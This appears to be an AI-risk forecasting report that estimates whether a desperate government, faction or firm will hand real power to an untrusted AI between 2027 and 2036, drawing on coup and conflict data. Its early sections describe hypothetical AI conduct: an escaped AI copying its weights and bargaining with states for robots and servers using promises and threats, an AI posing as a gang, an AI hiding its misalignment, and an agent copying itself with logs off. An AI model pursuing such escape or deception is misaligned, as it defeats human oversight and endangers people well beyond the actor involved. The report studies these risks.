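# How likely is it that some actor facing ruin will enlist an untrusted AI?

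## The question and where it comes from

Governments, armed factions and companies facing ruin sometimes accept help that they would refuse in safer times. Researchers in AI safety, the study of how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, have begun to ask whether that help might come from an AI system that nobody has good reason to trust. A junta about to lose a civil war might give such a system control of its drones. A failing data-centre company might let one run unmonitored on its machines. The chance that at least one actor does this matters because the damage could spread beyond that actor. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on how states could manage advanced AI, argues partly from a similar idea, that all nations share an interest in limiting the AI capabilities that rogue actors can obtain.

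### The event

This report estimates how likely it is that at least one actor facing ruin will enlist an untrusted AI between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2036. Each term needs a test, because two people who disagree about politics and about AI should still be able to agree on whether the event happened.

An actor facing ruin is a government, armed faction or firm whose leaders think it more likely than not that, unless its fortunes change, it will cease to exist or they will lose their power, freedom or lives. Minutes, diaries and court filings often show what the leaders believed, though sometimes only years later. Where such records are missing, this report relies on the judgement of well-informed outsiders at the time. A party heading for an ordinary election defeat doesn't qualify, because its leaders stay free and can run again. Nor does a state that is merely poor or isolated.

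Enlistment means giving an AI system real power (weapons, money, computers, command or legal cover) in return for help against a rival or a collapse. The two sides need not state a bargain, as long as the actor hands over the power to get the help. The power is real if the system can use it without a human approving each act, and if its misuse could seriously hurt people outside the organisation that granted it. Asking a chatbot for advice does not count. A general who asks a model how to break a siege and then gives his own orders has transferred no power to it, and he can stop consulting it at any time. Bad advice could still do great damage, but so many governments will ask an AI for advice that including it in the definition would make the answer a trivial yes.

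Two terms from *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) help distinguish enlisting an AI from only deploying it. The paper defines "deployment" as building AI into critical and widely connected infrastructure, such as military command, logistics and intelligence. It defines "affordances" as the permissions and capabilities that increase a system's power, such as access to important information or control over which actions to take. An army that uses a model to sort paperwork in its logistics office has deployed it, and enlists it once it lets the model move the ammunition.

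People may also offer an AI something without enlisting it. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes proposals to offer possibly uncooperative models money, or computing time for their favourite tasks, in exchange for work that humans can verify. A developer who tries this need not be facing ruin, and a small payment gives the AI little power.

An AI is untrusted when nobody has established its aims and obedience well enough to justify the power it would receive. Misalignment is a narrower idea, which *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) defines as a model's goals, and therefore its behaviour, deviating from what its developers or deployers intended. An untrusted system may be perfectly well aligned, but there is not enough evidence to show it. The same paper treats AI models as insiders, like employees who hold authorised access and could use it to do harm,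 and the comparison suggests a practical test. A model counts as untrusted unless, before the handover, evaluators independent of the actor examined it in this kind of role and found solid grounds to expect obedience. Greater access requires stronger evidence, so a model that has been tested well enough to work in an accounts department may still be untrusted in an artillery command.

If a government enlists an AI that has deceived it about the AI's aims, that AI still counts as untrusted, however confident the government is in it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how small groups could use AI to seize power, says that plotters are less likely to use an obviously misaligned system but might unwittingly use one that hides its misalignment.

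An enlistment is dated by the handover, whether or not the gamble later pays off. A secret enlistment in 2031 would still count for 2031 even if historians found the proof in 2050, so a "no" at the end of 2036 would be provisional.

A besieged government that lets an AI choose targets is a borderline case. The government keeps its power if an officer approves each strike the AI proposes and has the time and information to refuse. If the officer approves a target every few seconds, or the system fires by itself, the government has handed weapons to the AI, and whether the case fits the definition depends on whether the AI is trusted. A narrow targeting program that engineers have tested for years against exactly this kind of target may count as trusted, but a general-purpose model that the army downloaded last month does not.

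A firm three weeks from insolvency might give an AI agent its last two million dollars and tell it to trade, with no human approving the trades and no testing of the agent for such a job. This is not enlistment, because the likely worst outcome is a slightly messier version of the bankruptcy that was coming anyway. It would be enlistment if the firm owned a data centre and, in return for trading profits, let the agent copy itself onto the machines with the logs switched off.

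A harder case comes from *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with Carl Shulman, who researches the risks of advanced AI. The interviewer, podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, imagined an AI that poses as a criminal gang and asks a government for a server farm because Amazon won't rent it one. A collapsing state that agreed would give an AI real power without knowing it. The definition excludes this case because the estimate concerns how willing desperate people are to take a risk with an AI, and these people would think they were taking a risk with gangsters. Someone who cared only about the harm could reasonably include it, and would get a higher total.

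### Gambling for resurrection

Why would an actor in danger turn to something that might be worse? Political scientists usually explain this as gambling for resurrection, which means choosing a risky course with a poor average outcome because only an unlikely success would save the actor.

Suppose a ruler's army will certainly lose by spring unless a reckless offensive succeeds, which has a 5% chance of happening. He would lose everything in defeat, so give defeat a value of 0 for him and staying in power a value of 1. The offensive is worth 0.05 to him and surrender is worth 0, so he attacks. But suppose his country would lose 20 units of wealth and lives if he surrendered, 100 if the offensive failed and nothing if it succeeded. Then it loses 95 units on average if he attacks, nearly five times as much as if he surrenders. The ruler ignores the difference because the extra damage falls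 on other people, and a failed offensive leaves him no worse off than surrender.

The gamble is worth taking only while any way out is worth less to him than the chance of rescue. If a neighbour offers him a comfortable exile, which he values at 0.3 and would forfeit by attacking, he would be giving up 0.3 for 0.05 and should not attack. The same calculation applies if he enlists an untrusted AI instead of launching the offensive, which is why so much depends on how complete the ruin is.

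In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, Downs and Rocke (1994) derived the effect from the relationship between leaders and the public. Citizens can't easily tell whether a war was a sensible decision, so they judge the leader by how it turns out. The threat of removal discourages leaders from starting risky wars, but it also gives a leader a reason to keep fighting a war he is losing, since he would lose office if he stopped.

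A leader can have reason to gamble even without hidden information. *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) models a war whose state everybody knows and a leader who cares only about keeping office, which requires the support of more than half of a group of backers. If there are 200 backers, each with a 40% chance of supporting him, his chance of a majority is well under 1%. A gamble that is equally likely to lower each backer's probability to 30% or raise it to 50% leaves the average at 40%, but it raises his chance of keeping office to roughly one in four. He gains from any increase in spread while his expected support is below the threshold, but becomes cautious above it because he then has something to protect.

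The historical case is Germany's decision of 9 January 1917 to let submarines sink ships without restriction. By the end of 1916 the German leadership expected to lose a long war, and it feared that a peace without gains would bring down the monarchy. The submarines might force Britain to negotiate, but using them this way would probably bring the United States into the war, as the leaders admitted to one another. When Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg asked where Germany would stand if the admirals were wrong, the Admiralty asked what position he expected to be in by autumn without the submarines. President Wilson asked Congress to declare war on 2 April.

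Germany had launched the same kind of campaign in 1915 and again in 1916, and had backed down both times under pressure from neutral powers. The difference this time was how its leaders saw the alternative. The episode illustrates the mechanism well but is poor evidence of how often it occurs, since Goemans and Fey deliberately chose a case in which a gamble may have altered history, and they warn that it can't replace a test on many cases.

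At least one such test had the opposite result. In *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019) studied troubled American banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014 and found that they cut risk by slowing their lending, issuing shares and reducing dividends. Because supervisors watch banks closely, the finding doesn't fully apply to unsupervised actors such as juntas. Still, it shows that we can't assume an actor will gamble just because it is desperate.

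### Shulman's bargain

The case for worrying about AI in particular draws heavily on Shulman's interview. He starts from a world in which the great powers distrust each other and race ahead with AI, so the countries behind them would give up a lot for the newest capabilities. An AI that has escaped its developers' control could copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to other computers and offer a deal to the leaders of an isolated state such as North Korea, or a great power such as China or Russia. The state would provide workers and physical infrastructure to build robots or server farms that the AI controls, and in return the AI would provide technology that lets the state catch up.

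Shulman grants that the two sides would have trouble trusting each other. He thinks the AI could partly overcome this by providing things whose benefits the state can check immediately. It could also point out that if the state refuses, the leading powers will press on anyway, or another country or organisation may accept.

Patel was not convinced. He wondered what government would be stupid enough to think that helping an AI to build robot armies was sound strategy, and he hoped that even China or Russia would turn down such a Faustian bargain. Shulman replied that one might hope so, but that the AI would have many arguments available. It could claim to bear humanity no hostility and promise better treatment to whoever cooperated. It could combine the offer with threats, including threats to the lives of individual leaders. And again, others might accept. (He also mentioned the local allies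 of the conquistadors.)

His point about the others matters in two ways. For an outside observer, it shows why the number of governments matters, because Patel may be right about every government he can name and still be wrong about one that accepts. For a government considering the offer, it is a reason to say yes, because refusing adds little safety if a rival accepts next week. That reason gets stronger as the number of possible takers grows, so the number of actors and the willingness of each are not really independent. One actor's choice could also make others less willing, since a single public betrayal by an AI might put off everyone who came after.

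Shulman's scenario only partly overlaps with the event. His lagging states need not be facing ruin. North Korea's isolation, for example, does not alone mean that its leaders expect to fall. He also assumes that a very capable AI has escaped and is looking for patrons, but a faction could instead enlist an untrusted model that it had bought, stolen or downloaded.

### Smaller wars

Work by Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang bears more directly on desperate actors. They ask whether wars other than direct clashes between great powers, including civil and proxy wars, deserve more attention as a source of catastrophe in an age of advanced AI. Part of their answer concerns loss of control, by which they mean AI systems that act with substantial autonomy and pursue objectives that their operators can't reliably predict, constrain or override. They see three ways smaller wars could make it more likely or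 more harmful.

One is hasty deployment. War brings time pressure and scarcity, so commanders may settle for less safety if making a system safe reduces speed or capability. The paper notes that this assumes the actor fears defeat more than it fears a misaligned AI. It adds that conflict might instead make commanders warier of unpredictable systems, since a failure in battle can be devastating, and that making a system safe may reduce speed or capability only slightly. Ordinary competition between AI developers may also create the same haste without war.

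Another is granting AI risky affordances. A state worn down by long fighting runs short of officials and officers, and AI can fill the gaps in administration, intelligence and decision-making. A misaligned system in one of these roles would gain information, power and the freedom to act unobserved. Kempkey and colleagues find this most convincing for fragile states in prolonged conflicts. But they note that such states could keep humans in charge of decisions, and that AI might strengthen weak institutions by improving records and reducing corruption.

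The last is the difficulty of noticing and stopping a failure. Leaders who believe that early use of AI brings decisive advantage may commit to systems they can't easily withdraw, and many different AI systems and people interacting in a war zone can fail in ways nobody predicted. Outsiders may lack reliable information, be unable to trace the trouble to an AI, or lack the access to shut it down. But satellite images and AI-assisted analysis of public information could make war zones easier to observe, so the authors suspect that stopping a failure is a larger problem than noticing one.

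Hasty deployment and risky affordances are directly relevant to whether an actor enlists an untrusted AI. The difficulty of detection matters mostly after enlistment, although it also means that an enlistment could go unnoticed for years.

Kempkey and colleagues decline to give numerical probabilities for these risks. They break the risks of great-power war and terrorism into factors and rate several of them on the verbal probability scale that British intelligence analysts use. They judge the mechanisms for loss of control too speculative even for verbal ratings, warn of "false precision", and call the subject a priority for further work. Their whole analysis is conditional on smaller powers and non-state groups obtaining sufficiently capable AI, and they do not forecast when that might happen.

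Their caution deserves weight, but it applies to some parts of the narrower event defined above more than others. Scholars have counted coups and wars for decades, and courts record bankruptcies, so an estimate of how many actors are in danger can rest on data. There is no such record of how cornered leaders respond to an AI's help, so any estimate of their willingness to use it must have a wide range. Neither Kempkey and colleagues nor Shulman, in his account of the bargain, offers a probability for the event that could serve as a starting point.

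### The argument in premises

Put together, the reasoning behind the worry runs as follows.

- P1: Over ten years, many actors face ruin.
- P2: Some of them could enlist an untrusted AI.
- P3: Each of those has some chance of doing so.
- Conclusion: Probably at least one will.

Counts of threatened governments, losing sides in wars and failing firms can be used to test P1, but they need to be checked for duplicates because one collapsing state can appear in several datasets. Testing P2 requires finding out who could obtain a powerful model, the computers to run it and the people to operate it. N is the number of exposed actors, meaning those that both face ruin and could enlist such a system, with each counted once.

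P3 concerns the per-actor probability, p, the chance that one exposed actor enlists an untrusted AI during one episode of danger. The best available evidence about p is past cases of desperate actors and dangerous help. Patel's doubt is about P3, since he could accept P1 and P2 and still think p is close to zero.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises as they stand, because "some chance" may be tiny. If 20 exposed actors each had a 10% chance of enlisting an untrusted AI and chose independently, at least one would very likely do so. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance, the total would be about 2%. Independence is itself a doubtful assumption. A shared cause, meaning a condition that affects many actors' choices together, could make them all refuse or lead several to accept at once. For example, if no suitable AI exists before 2037, a long list of desperate governments does not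 raise the aggregate probability, which is the chance that at least one exposed actor enlists an untrusted AI in the period. Any estimate that combines the number of exposed actors (N) with each one's chance (p) therefore has to allow for shared causes, and the record of earlier forecasts built this way gives some idea of how much to trust the result.

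## Counting governments that could be overthrown

P1, the claim that many actors face ruin over ten years, is easiest to test on governments because political scientists have listed coups for decades. The result depends partly on whether one counts rulers, regimes or states. A regime here means the group of people who decide who governs, and the rules they follow.

Chad shows why the choice of what to count matters. In April 2021 rebels killed Idriss Déby, the country's president since 1990, in battle. According to *African coups in the COVID-19 era* (2023), the army then suspended the constitution and made his son interim president, although the head of the national assembly was next in line. A count of rulers includes this case because Déby was killed. A count of regimes arguably excludes it, since the same family and officers kept control, and the Chadian state never came close to disappearing.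 Lists of coups include it as a success because the army took power illegally.

The best unit to count is a ruling group during one period when it could be overthrown. Its members would lose the most if the government fell, and they would decide whether to enlist an AI. One country can therefore add several actors to the count in a decade. Soldiers in Burkina Faso overthrew two governments in 2022, and each government could have decided separately whether to enlist one.

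### Coups since 1950

The most widely used list of coup attempts comes from Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). They define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military, or by other elites inside the state, to unseat the sitting chief executive. An attempt counts even if nobody dies. The definition excludes rebels and crowds, because they act from outside the state, and foreign invasions, such as the Tanzanian attack that drove out Uganda's Idi Amin in 1979. It also excludes lawful pressure, such as a Thai general's public advice to his prime minister to resign in 2008, and "self-coups", in which a ruler seizes extra powers for himself.

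Powell and Thyne count a coup attempt as successful if the plotters take power and hold it for at least seven days. The Soviet plotters of 1991 removed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days, so their attempt counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne admit that the limit is somewhat arbitrary, but they prefer it to asking whether the plotters installed the government they wanted, because nearly all plotters claim to want democracy and nobody can check whether they mean it. The limit matters little here, because a ruler who regains office after three days was still in danger of losing it.

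Powell and Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. By October 2023 their data held 492 attempts and 245 successes, according to *Coups in Africa*, a survey by the American broadcaster Voice of America. If they did not revise the earlier entries, there were 35 new attempts in just under 13 years, or about 27 per decade, compared with 75 per decade before.

Most of the fall came after the Cold War. Qi (2024), in *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, used the same data to list the 15 years with the most attempts, and none is later than 1991. Six years of the 1960s had a total of 86 attempts, and five years of the 1970s had 59. Powell and Thyne counted almost three dozen in the decade to 2010. VOA gives a breakdown by decade for Africa, where coups have been most common.

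| Period | Attempts in Africa | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1959 | 6 | 3 |
| 1960–1969 | 41 | 25 |
| 1970–1979 | 42 | 18 |
| 1980–1989 | 39 | 22 |
| 1990–1999 | 39 | 16 |
| 2000–2009 | 22 | 8 |
| 2010–2019 | 17 | 8 |
| 2020–October 2023 | 14 | 9 |

The last row covers less than four years, so Africa was on course for nearly 40 attempts in the 2020s, about as many as in the 1980s. Coups elsewhere had become rare. Axios' *Coups are making a comeback* reported in January 2022 that, in Powell and Thyne's data, Myanmar's coup of February 2021 was the only attempt outside Africa since 2016.

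Any count for 2016 to 2026 is provisional. Powell and Thyne have added a tentative entry for an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, and they warn that their next updates will bring "substantial revisions". Still, comparing successive versions of their data gives a fair estimate. *Count of coups by Powell and Thyne* describes a version that ran to 2015 and had 474 attempts. The October 2023 total was 18 higher.

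At least five more attempts followed. Soldiers failed to take power in Bolivia in June 2024 and succeeded in Madagascar in October 2025. In November 2025 officers in Guinea-Bissau arrested the president and swore in a general, according to Vanguard's *G/Bissau military appoints general as strongman following coup* (2025). The next month soldiers in Benin announced on television that they had removed President Patrice Talon, but the foreign minister said that large parts of the army were still loyal, according to TRT World's *Soldiers in Benin announce power grab, removing President Talon*. That attempt failed, as did one by mutineers in Niger.

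That makes about 23 attempts from 2016 to August 2026, though Powell and Thyne's revisions could easily change the figure by three or four. Fourteen succeeded. Ten of those are on VOA's list of deposed African leaders, and the others were in Chad, Myanmar, Guinea-Bissau and Madagascar. The success rate of about 60% is higher than the historical rate of half, so a ruler who faces an open coup attempt today is more likely than not to lose.

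### Why the totals differ

The University of Illinois's Cline Center keeps a much longer list, the *Coup d'État Project*. The latest version has 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026: 472 realised coups, 408 attempted coups and 281 conspiracies. Even without the conspiracies, the total is 880, compared with Powell and Thyne's roughly 500.

The Cline Center's five extra years explain a little of the gap, and its wider definition explains much more. It includes self-coups and coups by rebels, but labels them so that users can remove them. Powell and Thyne started with 14 earlier lists and discarded about 810 of the alleged events in them. For 171 of these, they found no evidence that anything had happened. Another 167 involved no open move against the ruler, 153 were ordinary rebel fighting and 52 were self-coups. The Cline Center later reviewed the discarded events and added 66 to its own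 list.

Changes of this kind can be mistaken for a rise in coups. The Cline Center added 161 events in its releases of January 2025 and February 2026, which raised the total by about 16%. Only 48 of them came from its annual search for new events, while the 66 from Powell and Thyne and 47 from another dataset, Colpus, made up the rest. Most of the increase therefore came from reassessing old cases.

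Colpus, which John Chin, David Carter and Joseph Wright published in 2021, sorts coups by type and, in particular, separates plots to replace a whole regime from plots to replace only its leader. It lists 222 attempts in Africa between 1946 and 2022, while Powell and Thyne list 220 between 1950 and October 2023. The two lists also agree closely on the recent wave. Colpus has 11 African attempts from August 2020 to November 2022, and adding the 2023 coups in Niger and Gabon and the fighting that broke out in Sudan that April gives VOA's total of 14.

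This agreement would be more reassuring if the researchers didn't use one another's lists. The Center for Systemic Peace, for example, checked its own coup list against Powell and Thyne's in 2011 and added some cases, according to its *Coup Data Codebook 2015*. Comparing the lists also won't reveal an event that all of them missed because no major newspaper covered it. Powell and Thyne took 77% of their citations from the *New York Times*. They found no statistically significant clustering by region or year among the events they couldn't verify, but the lists are most likely to be missing failed attempts in places with few foreign reporters.

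Experts can also disagree about how many coups a single country has had. Pew Research Center (2017), using the Center for Systemic Peace's data, gave Thailand ten successful coups since the Second World War and Bolivia eight. Qi's tables from Powell and Thyne's data give Thailand eight and Bolivia eleven. Part of the difference comes from Pew's earlier starting year, but that can't explain why Pew's count for Bolivia is lower.

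Powell and Thyne's narrow list is the better base for counting endangered governments. Each entry records an open attempt by somebody inside the state to remove the ruler, which is strong evidence of danger. The Cline Center's conspiracies will be useful later for estimating how many threats never led to an open attempt.

### Rulers, regimes and states

Coups are only one way for a ruler to fall. Archigos, a dataset by Hein Goemans, Kristian Gleditsch and Giacomo Chiozza (2009), covers the leaders of nearly every country from 1875 and records how each left office and whether exile, prison or death followed. Powell and Thyne recommend it for studying irregular changes of power in general. It also suits the definition of an actor facing ruin, because it separates rulers who lost their freedom or lives from those who retired.

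Archigos does not cover the whole of the past decade, but its categories are easy to apply to recent events. Since 2016, coups have removed at least 13 rulers, and five more fell in other ways. Rebels killed Idriss Déby in Chad (the coup that followed his death removed nobody, so it is not counted), drove Ashraf Ghani from Afghanistan in 2021 and ended Bashar al-Assad's rule in Syria in 2024. A mass uprising forced out Sheikh Hasina in Bangladesh in 2024, and American troops seized Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela in January 2026. The total of 18 is equivalent to about 17 per decade. It would be higher if it included presidents such as Sri Lanka's Gotabaya Rajapaksa, who fled from protesters in 2022 and then resigned. Between 1950 and 2010, successful coups alone removed about 37 governments per decade, so forcible removal is now roughly half as common or less.

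Regimes fall less often than rulers, because a regime can replace its leader and stay in power. Zimbabwe's ruling party survived the removal of Robert Mugabe in 2017. In 2021, Colonel Assimi Goïta overthrew a transitional government in Mali that he had helped to set up. In Burkina Faso, one officer replaced another as head of the junta in September 2022. In Venezuela, Maduro's vice-president succeeded him. The ruling group kept control in these four cases and in Chad, but lost it in about 13 of the 18.

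The longer record of regimes gives larger numbers, but it mixes violent and peaceful endings. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, 2014) identifies 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. Several dozen were still standing in 2010, so somewhat more than 200 had broken down, or over 30 per decade. About half of these breakdowns led to another autocracy rather than to democracy. The paper also records how violent each transition was, because some dictatorships negotiate their way out or lose an election and accept the result.

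*Patterns of Regime Breakdown Since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2020) catalogues almost 2,000 regimes in 197 political units between 1789 and 2016, which implies around 80 breakdowns per decade. Coups are among the most common causes in the data, but so are changes that the incumbents guided themselves. A ruler who rewrites the constitution to suit himself, for example, ends one regime and begins another without being under threat. Using the full count for P1 would therefore include many governments that were in no danger.

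Regime type does help identify the governments most at risk of a coup. Qi sorted Powell and Thyne's list of coups using the regime categories of Geddes and colleagues. Military regimes accounted for only 5.6% of country-years (one country observed for one year) but more than 22% of coups. Regimes built around one strongman accounted for 13% of country-years and 23% of coups. Regimes with a dominant ruling party had a smaller share of coups than of country-years. Juntas are therefore unusually good candidates for this part of the count, and the wave of coups since 2020 has created several new ones.

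The complete loss of a state is much rarer. In *State Death* (2007), Tanisha Fazal counted a state as dead when it formally lost control of its foreign policy to another state. About a third of the states that had existed since 1816 had died by this definition, most of them violently, but violent deaths almost stopped after 1945. The well-known exceptions are South Vietnam in 1975 and Kuwait for seven months in 1990–91.

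A state can also collapse from within while remaining internationally recognized, as Somalia did in 1991. The Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics funded by the Central Intelligence Agency, began as an effort to predict such failures. It found fewer than 20 cases between 1955 and 1998 in which central authority collapsed for several years. These were too few for statistical analysis, so the researchers added revolutions, ethnic wars, mass killings and abrupt changes of regime.

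A decade might therefore include fewer than five states facing ruin, but it includes at least 17 rulers facing ruin. The two counts overlap, so adding them would count some actors twice.

### Governments that feared a fall and survived

All these data cover only governments that fell or faced an open attempt to overthrow them. But whether an actor faces ruin depends, by definition, on what its leaders expect, and many governments whose leaders expected to fall must have survived without appearing in any list of coups.

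Niger's junta was nearly overthrown on 29 August 2026, when mutinous soldiers attacked the presidential palace and other sites in the capital. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) called the attack the junta's most significant challenge since it took power in 2023. The presidential guard pushed the soldiers back from the palace. A diplomatic source told AFP that the guard had also recaptured the air base with Russian help (Ehigiator, *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup*, 2026). Powell and Thyne list the event because the soldiers moved openly. They leave out plots, so they would not have listed it if the guard had arrested the soldiers the day before.

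There are good reasons to exclude alleged plots, because newspapers often miss plots and governments invent them to justify arrests. But some excluded cases point to real danger. In October 2025 Guinea-Bissau's army said it had stopped an attempt to subvert the constitutional order and arrested several senior officers. The following month other officers overthrew the president. In 2022 Niger's government accused a former interior minister of plotting while President Mohamed Bazoum was abroad, and in July 2023 Bazoum's own guards deposed him. Both accusations may have been false, but both governments had reason to fear being overthrown before anyone openly attacked them.

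The lists can also mislead in the other direction, because not every ruler who falls saw it coming. Guinea-Bissau's president, Umaro Sissoco Embaló, had been the favourite to win a second term that very week, and observers considered the general who replaced him to be close to him. If Embaló went into that Wednesday expecting to stay in office, he did not meet the definition until the shooting started. (Whether a coup leaves its target enough time to enlist an AI is a separate problem, which belongs with the question of who could obtain one.)

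Statistical forecasts of coup risk don't fill the gap, because a country at high risk is usually not a government facing ruin. *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?* describes how London School of Economics students studied 150 countries over four decades and found that rapid political and economic changes predicted coups more reliably than long-run conditions did. Qi puts the historical frequency at about one attempt for every 25 country-years, and the recent rate is closer to one in 90. If 20 unstable governments each had a one-in-ten chance of a coup attempt in any year, they would together suffer about two attempts a year, nearly the recent total for the whole world, yet none of them should expect to fall that year. Counting all 20 as facing ruin would stretch the definition far beyond the people who think they have nothing to lose.

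A count of recorded plots is a better guide. The Cline Center lists 281 conspiracies and 880 realised or attempted coups, or about one conspiracy for every three coups. Patrick McGowan found a higher ratio in sub-Saharan Africa from 1956 to 2001, with 139 reported plots and 188 successful or failed attempts, or about three plots for every four attempts. Marshall's *Coups d'Etat in Africa, 1946-2004* treats merely alleged plots separately, which suggests how uncertain any such ratio is. Some reported plots were invented, and some real ones never became public. A ruler whose soldiers have gone unpaid for months may also expect to fall even though nobody has yet begun to plot.

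The number of rulers overthrown also limits the count. Leaders meet the definition only if they think they are more likely than not to fall. If they all judged this accurately and nothing improved their position, more than half of those who expected to fall would do so. About 17 rulers per decade fall by force, so fewer than 34 per decade would have expected to, even if all 17 were among them.

Neither assumption holds in practice. Governments in danger look for rescue, as Niger's junta did when it relied on Russian troops, and some of them find it. Rulers can also be wrong about their danger. A dictator surrounded by informers may expect a coup that nobody is planning, and he could gamble on that belief. Both possibilities raise the number of frightened governments above 34, but the rulers who were caught by surprise lower it.

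### A low, middle and high count

These considerations fit into a short formula:

governments facing ruin = R × a × (1 + s)

R is the number of governments per decade that suffer a coup attempt or another forcible removal, and a is the share of those governments whose leaders expected to fall. For each government in that share, s is the number of other governments whose leaders also expected to fall but survived without an open attempt.

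R is about 25 per decade, based on the recent record. There have been 23 coup attempts since 2016, and the removals in Afghanistan, Syria, Bangladesh and Venezuela bring the total to 27 cases in ten years and eight months. The value of a has to come from judgement, because nobody has systematically recorded what threatened rulers believed. The plot ratios suggest that s is at least a third to three-quarters, and higher if many dangers stay secret.

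| | R | a | s | Governments facing ruin per decade | Share of them that fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | about two-thirds |
| Middle | 25 | 0.6 | 1 | 30 | about one-third |
| High | 45 | 0.75 | 2 | about 100 | under one-quarter |

The last column helps readers judge whether each row is believable. It assumes that about two-thirds of the governments in R fall, as they have since 2016. In the low row, leaders are rather good at knowing when they are doomed, and they survive such danger only if an open attempt to overthrow them fails. That is probably too strict. The high row is right only if more than three-quarters of the governments that expect to fall survive. This could happen if rulers are often paranoid or often rescued, but then the count includes many actors who were in less danger than they thought.

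The three values of R also allow for different futures. The low row represents a return to something like the 2010s, when Africa had 17 coup attempts. The high row continues the 2020 to 2023 pace of about 40 attempts per decade worldwide and adds a few removals by rebels, crowds or foreign armies. Powell told VOA in 2023 that he expected more coups in the coming years than people had become used to, but that he would be surprised if the very high rate continued. The middle row fits that view better than the high row does.

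None of the rows includes plotters, although some plotters face ruin too. Qi cites Idi Amin, who overthrew Uganda's president in 1971 while the president was trying to remove him from command of the army. An officer in that position might turn to an AI for the same reason the ruler he fears would. Only a minority of plotters act to save themselves, and most of those have few resources that a government lacks, so leaving them out probably lowers the count by a handful of actors per decade rather than dozens.

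Some of the governments in the table are also losing civil wars, so a count of losing sides would include them again unless the duplicates were removed. Before that correction, about 30 governments per decade is a reasonable central figure. The range from 10 to 100 is wide mainly because a and s are guesses. Even with R fixed at 25, their low and high values give results from about 12 to 56.

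## Counting sides that could lose a war outright

War can destroy governments that no coup could overthrow, and it also endangers armed factions, which the lists of coups leave out. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) recorded 65 state-based conflicts in 2025, the most in any year since 1946. It counts a conflict as state-based if at least one party is a government and fighting kills at least 25 people in a calendar year. Of the 65, eight were between states, and thirteen were wars, meaning they caused at least 1,000 battle deaths.

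Far fewer actors faced ruin in 2025 than the 130 we get by counting two sides for every conflict, because some governments appear in the list several times and most of the parties did not expect to lose everything. Heavy losses don't show that a side faces ruin either. *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (Bartlett, 2026) gives the Uppsala researchers' estimate that the war in Ukraine killed 77,700 people on the Russian side in 2025 and 14,000 on the Ukrainian side, but Russia's leaders could fail in Ukraine and still go on governing Russia.

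### Distinct conflicts and distinct groups

Most of the conflicts active in 2025 began in earlier years. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2025) counted 61 for 2024 and 59 for 2023, and a war that ran through all three years is in all three totals. The annual totals from 2016 to 2025 add up to roughly 550 conflict-years (one conflict active in one year). There were about 100 distinct conflicts if the average one was active in five or six of those years, and nearly 140 if it was active in only four. There were at least 65, because 2025 alone had that many. UCDP's dataset of every pair of opponents in every year would give an exact number, but a rough one is enough here because the final count depends much more on how wars end.

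The number of governments at war is smaller than the number of conflicts. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026), an annual report from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), places the 65 conflicts in 35 countries, only 16 of which had a single conflict. Myanmar had five civil conflicts at once, but its junta counts as only one government that could fall. Israel also had five conflicts, which DW's *'Conflict Trends': Civil wars, international fights hit high* (2026) lists as Gaza, Syria, Lebanon, Iran and the Houthis in Yemen.

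For rebels, by contrast, counting conflicts gives too low a number. Kreutz (2021), in *UCDP Conflict Termination Dataset Codebook*, explains that the program defines a conflict by what the parties disagree about, so one conflict can include several armed organisations, either together or one after another. A hundred conflicts might therefore involve about 150 armed groups. Even that number should be used carefully, because rebel groups merge and change their aims. The program treats the Chechen separatists as a new party from 2008, when they began to fight for an emirate across the Caucasus, although many of the fighters were the same and faced the same danger.

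### Whose existence is at stake

A side in a war faces ruin when two conditions hold. First, its enemy is trying to remove it, or at least its leaders, and not just to take some land or change a policy. Second, its own leaders think the enemy will probably succeed unless something changes. The enemy's demands and its treatment of earlier prisoners are evidence for the first condition. The best signs of the second are the loss of a foreign protector, mass desertion, or an enemy army close to the capital or the last stronghold. The side enters the count on the first day both conditions hold and leaves it when either stops holding.

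The first condition depends mostly on whether the war is about who governs the country or who controls a piece of it. The Uppsala data label every conflict as a dispute over government, territory or both. In a war over territory, defeat usually spares the government but may destroy the side trying to break away. Armenia lost a war with Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh in November 2020, and its prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, still won an early election seven months later. When Azerbaijan attacked again in September 2023, the Armenian authorities inside Nagorno-Karabakh surrendered within a day, and their unrecognised state dissolved itself.

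Fights over who governs are closer to all or nothing. Fearon and Laitin (2008), in *Civil war termination*, explain this with a model in which a government and a rebel group can either fight on or share power. If they share power, one of them soon seizes all of it and has good reason to eliminate the other, because a rival left alone could go back to war. Let c be what each period of fighting costs each side, d what the loser suffers in each later period from death, prison or persecution, and p the chance that a period of fighting ends in stalemate. If eliminating the loser costs the winner almost nothing, there is a deal that both sides prefer to war only when

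2c ≥ pd

With a 90% chance of stalemate, d can be at most about 2.2 times c. Leaders who expect a cell or a grave will usually rate defeat as worse than that, so they keep fighting. (The result assumes that power-sharing always collapses at once, which the authors admit is a stark simplification.)

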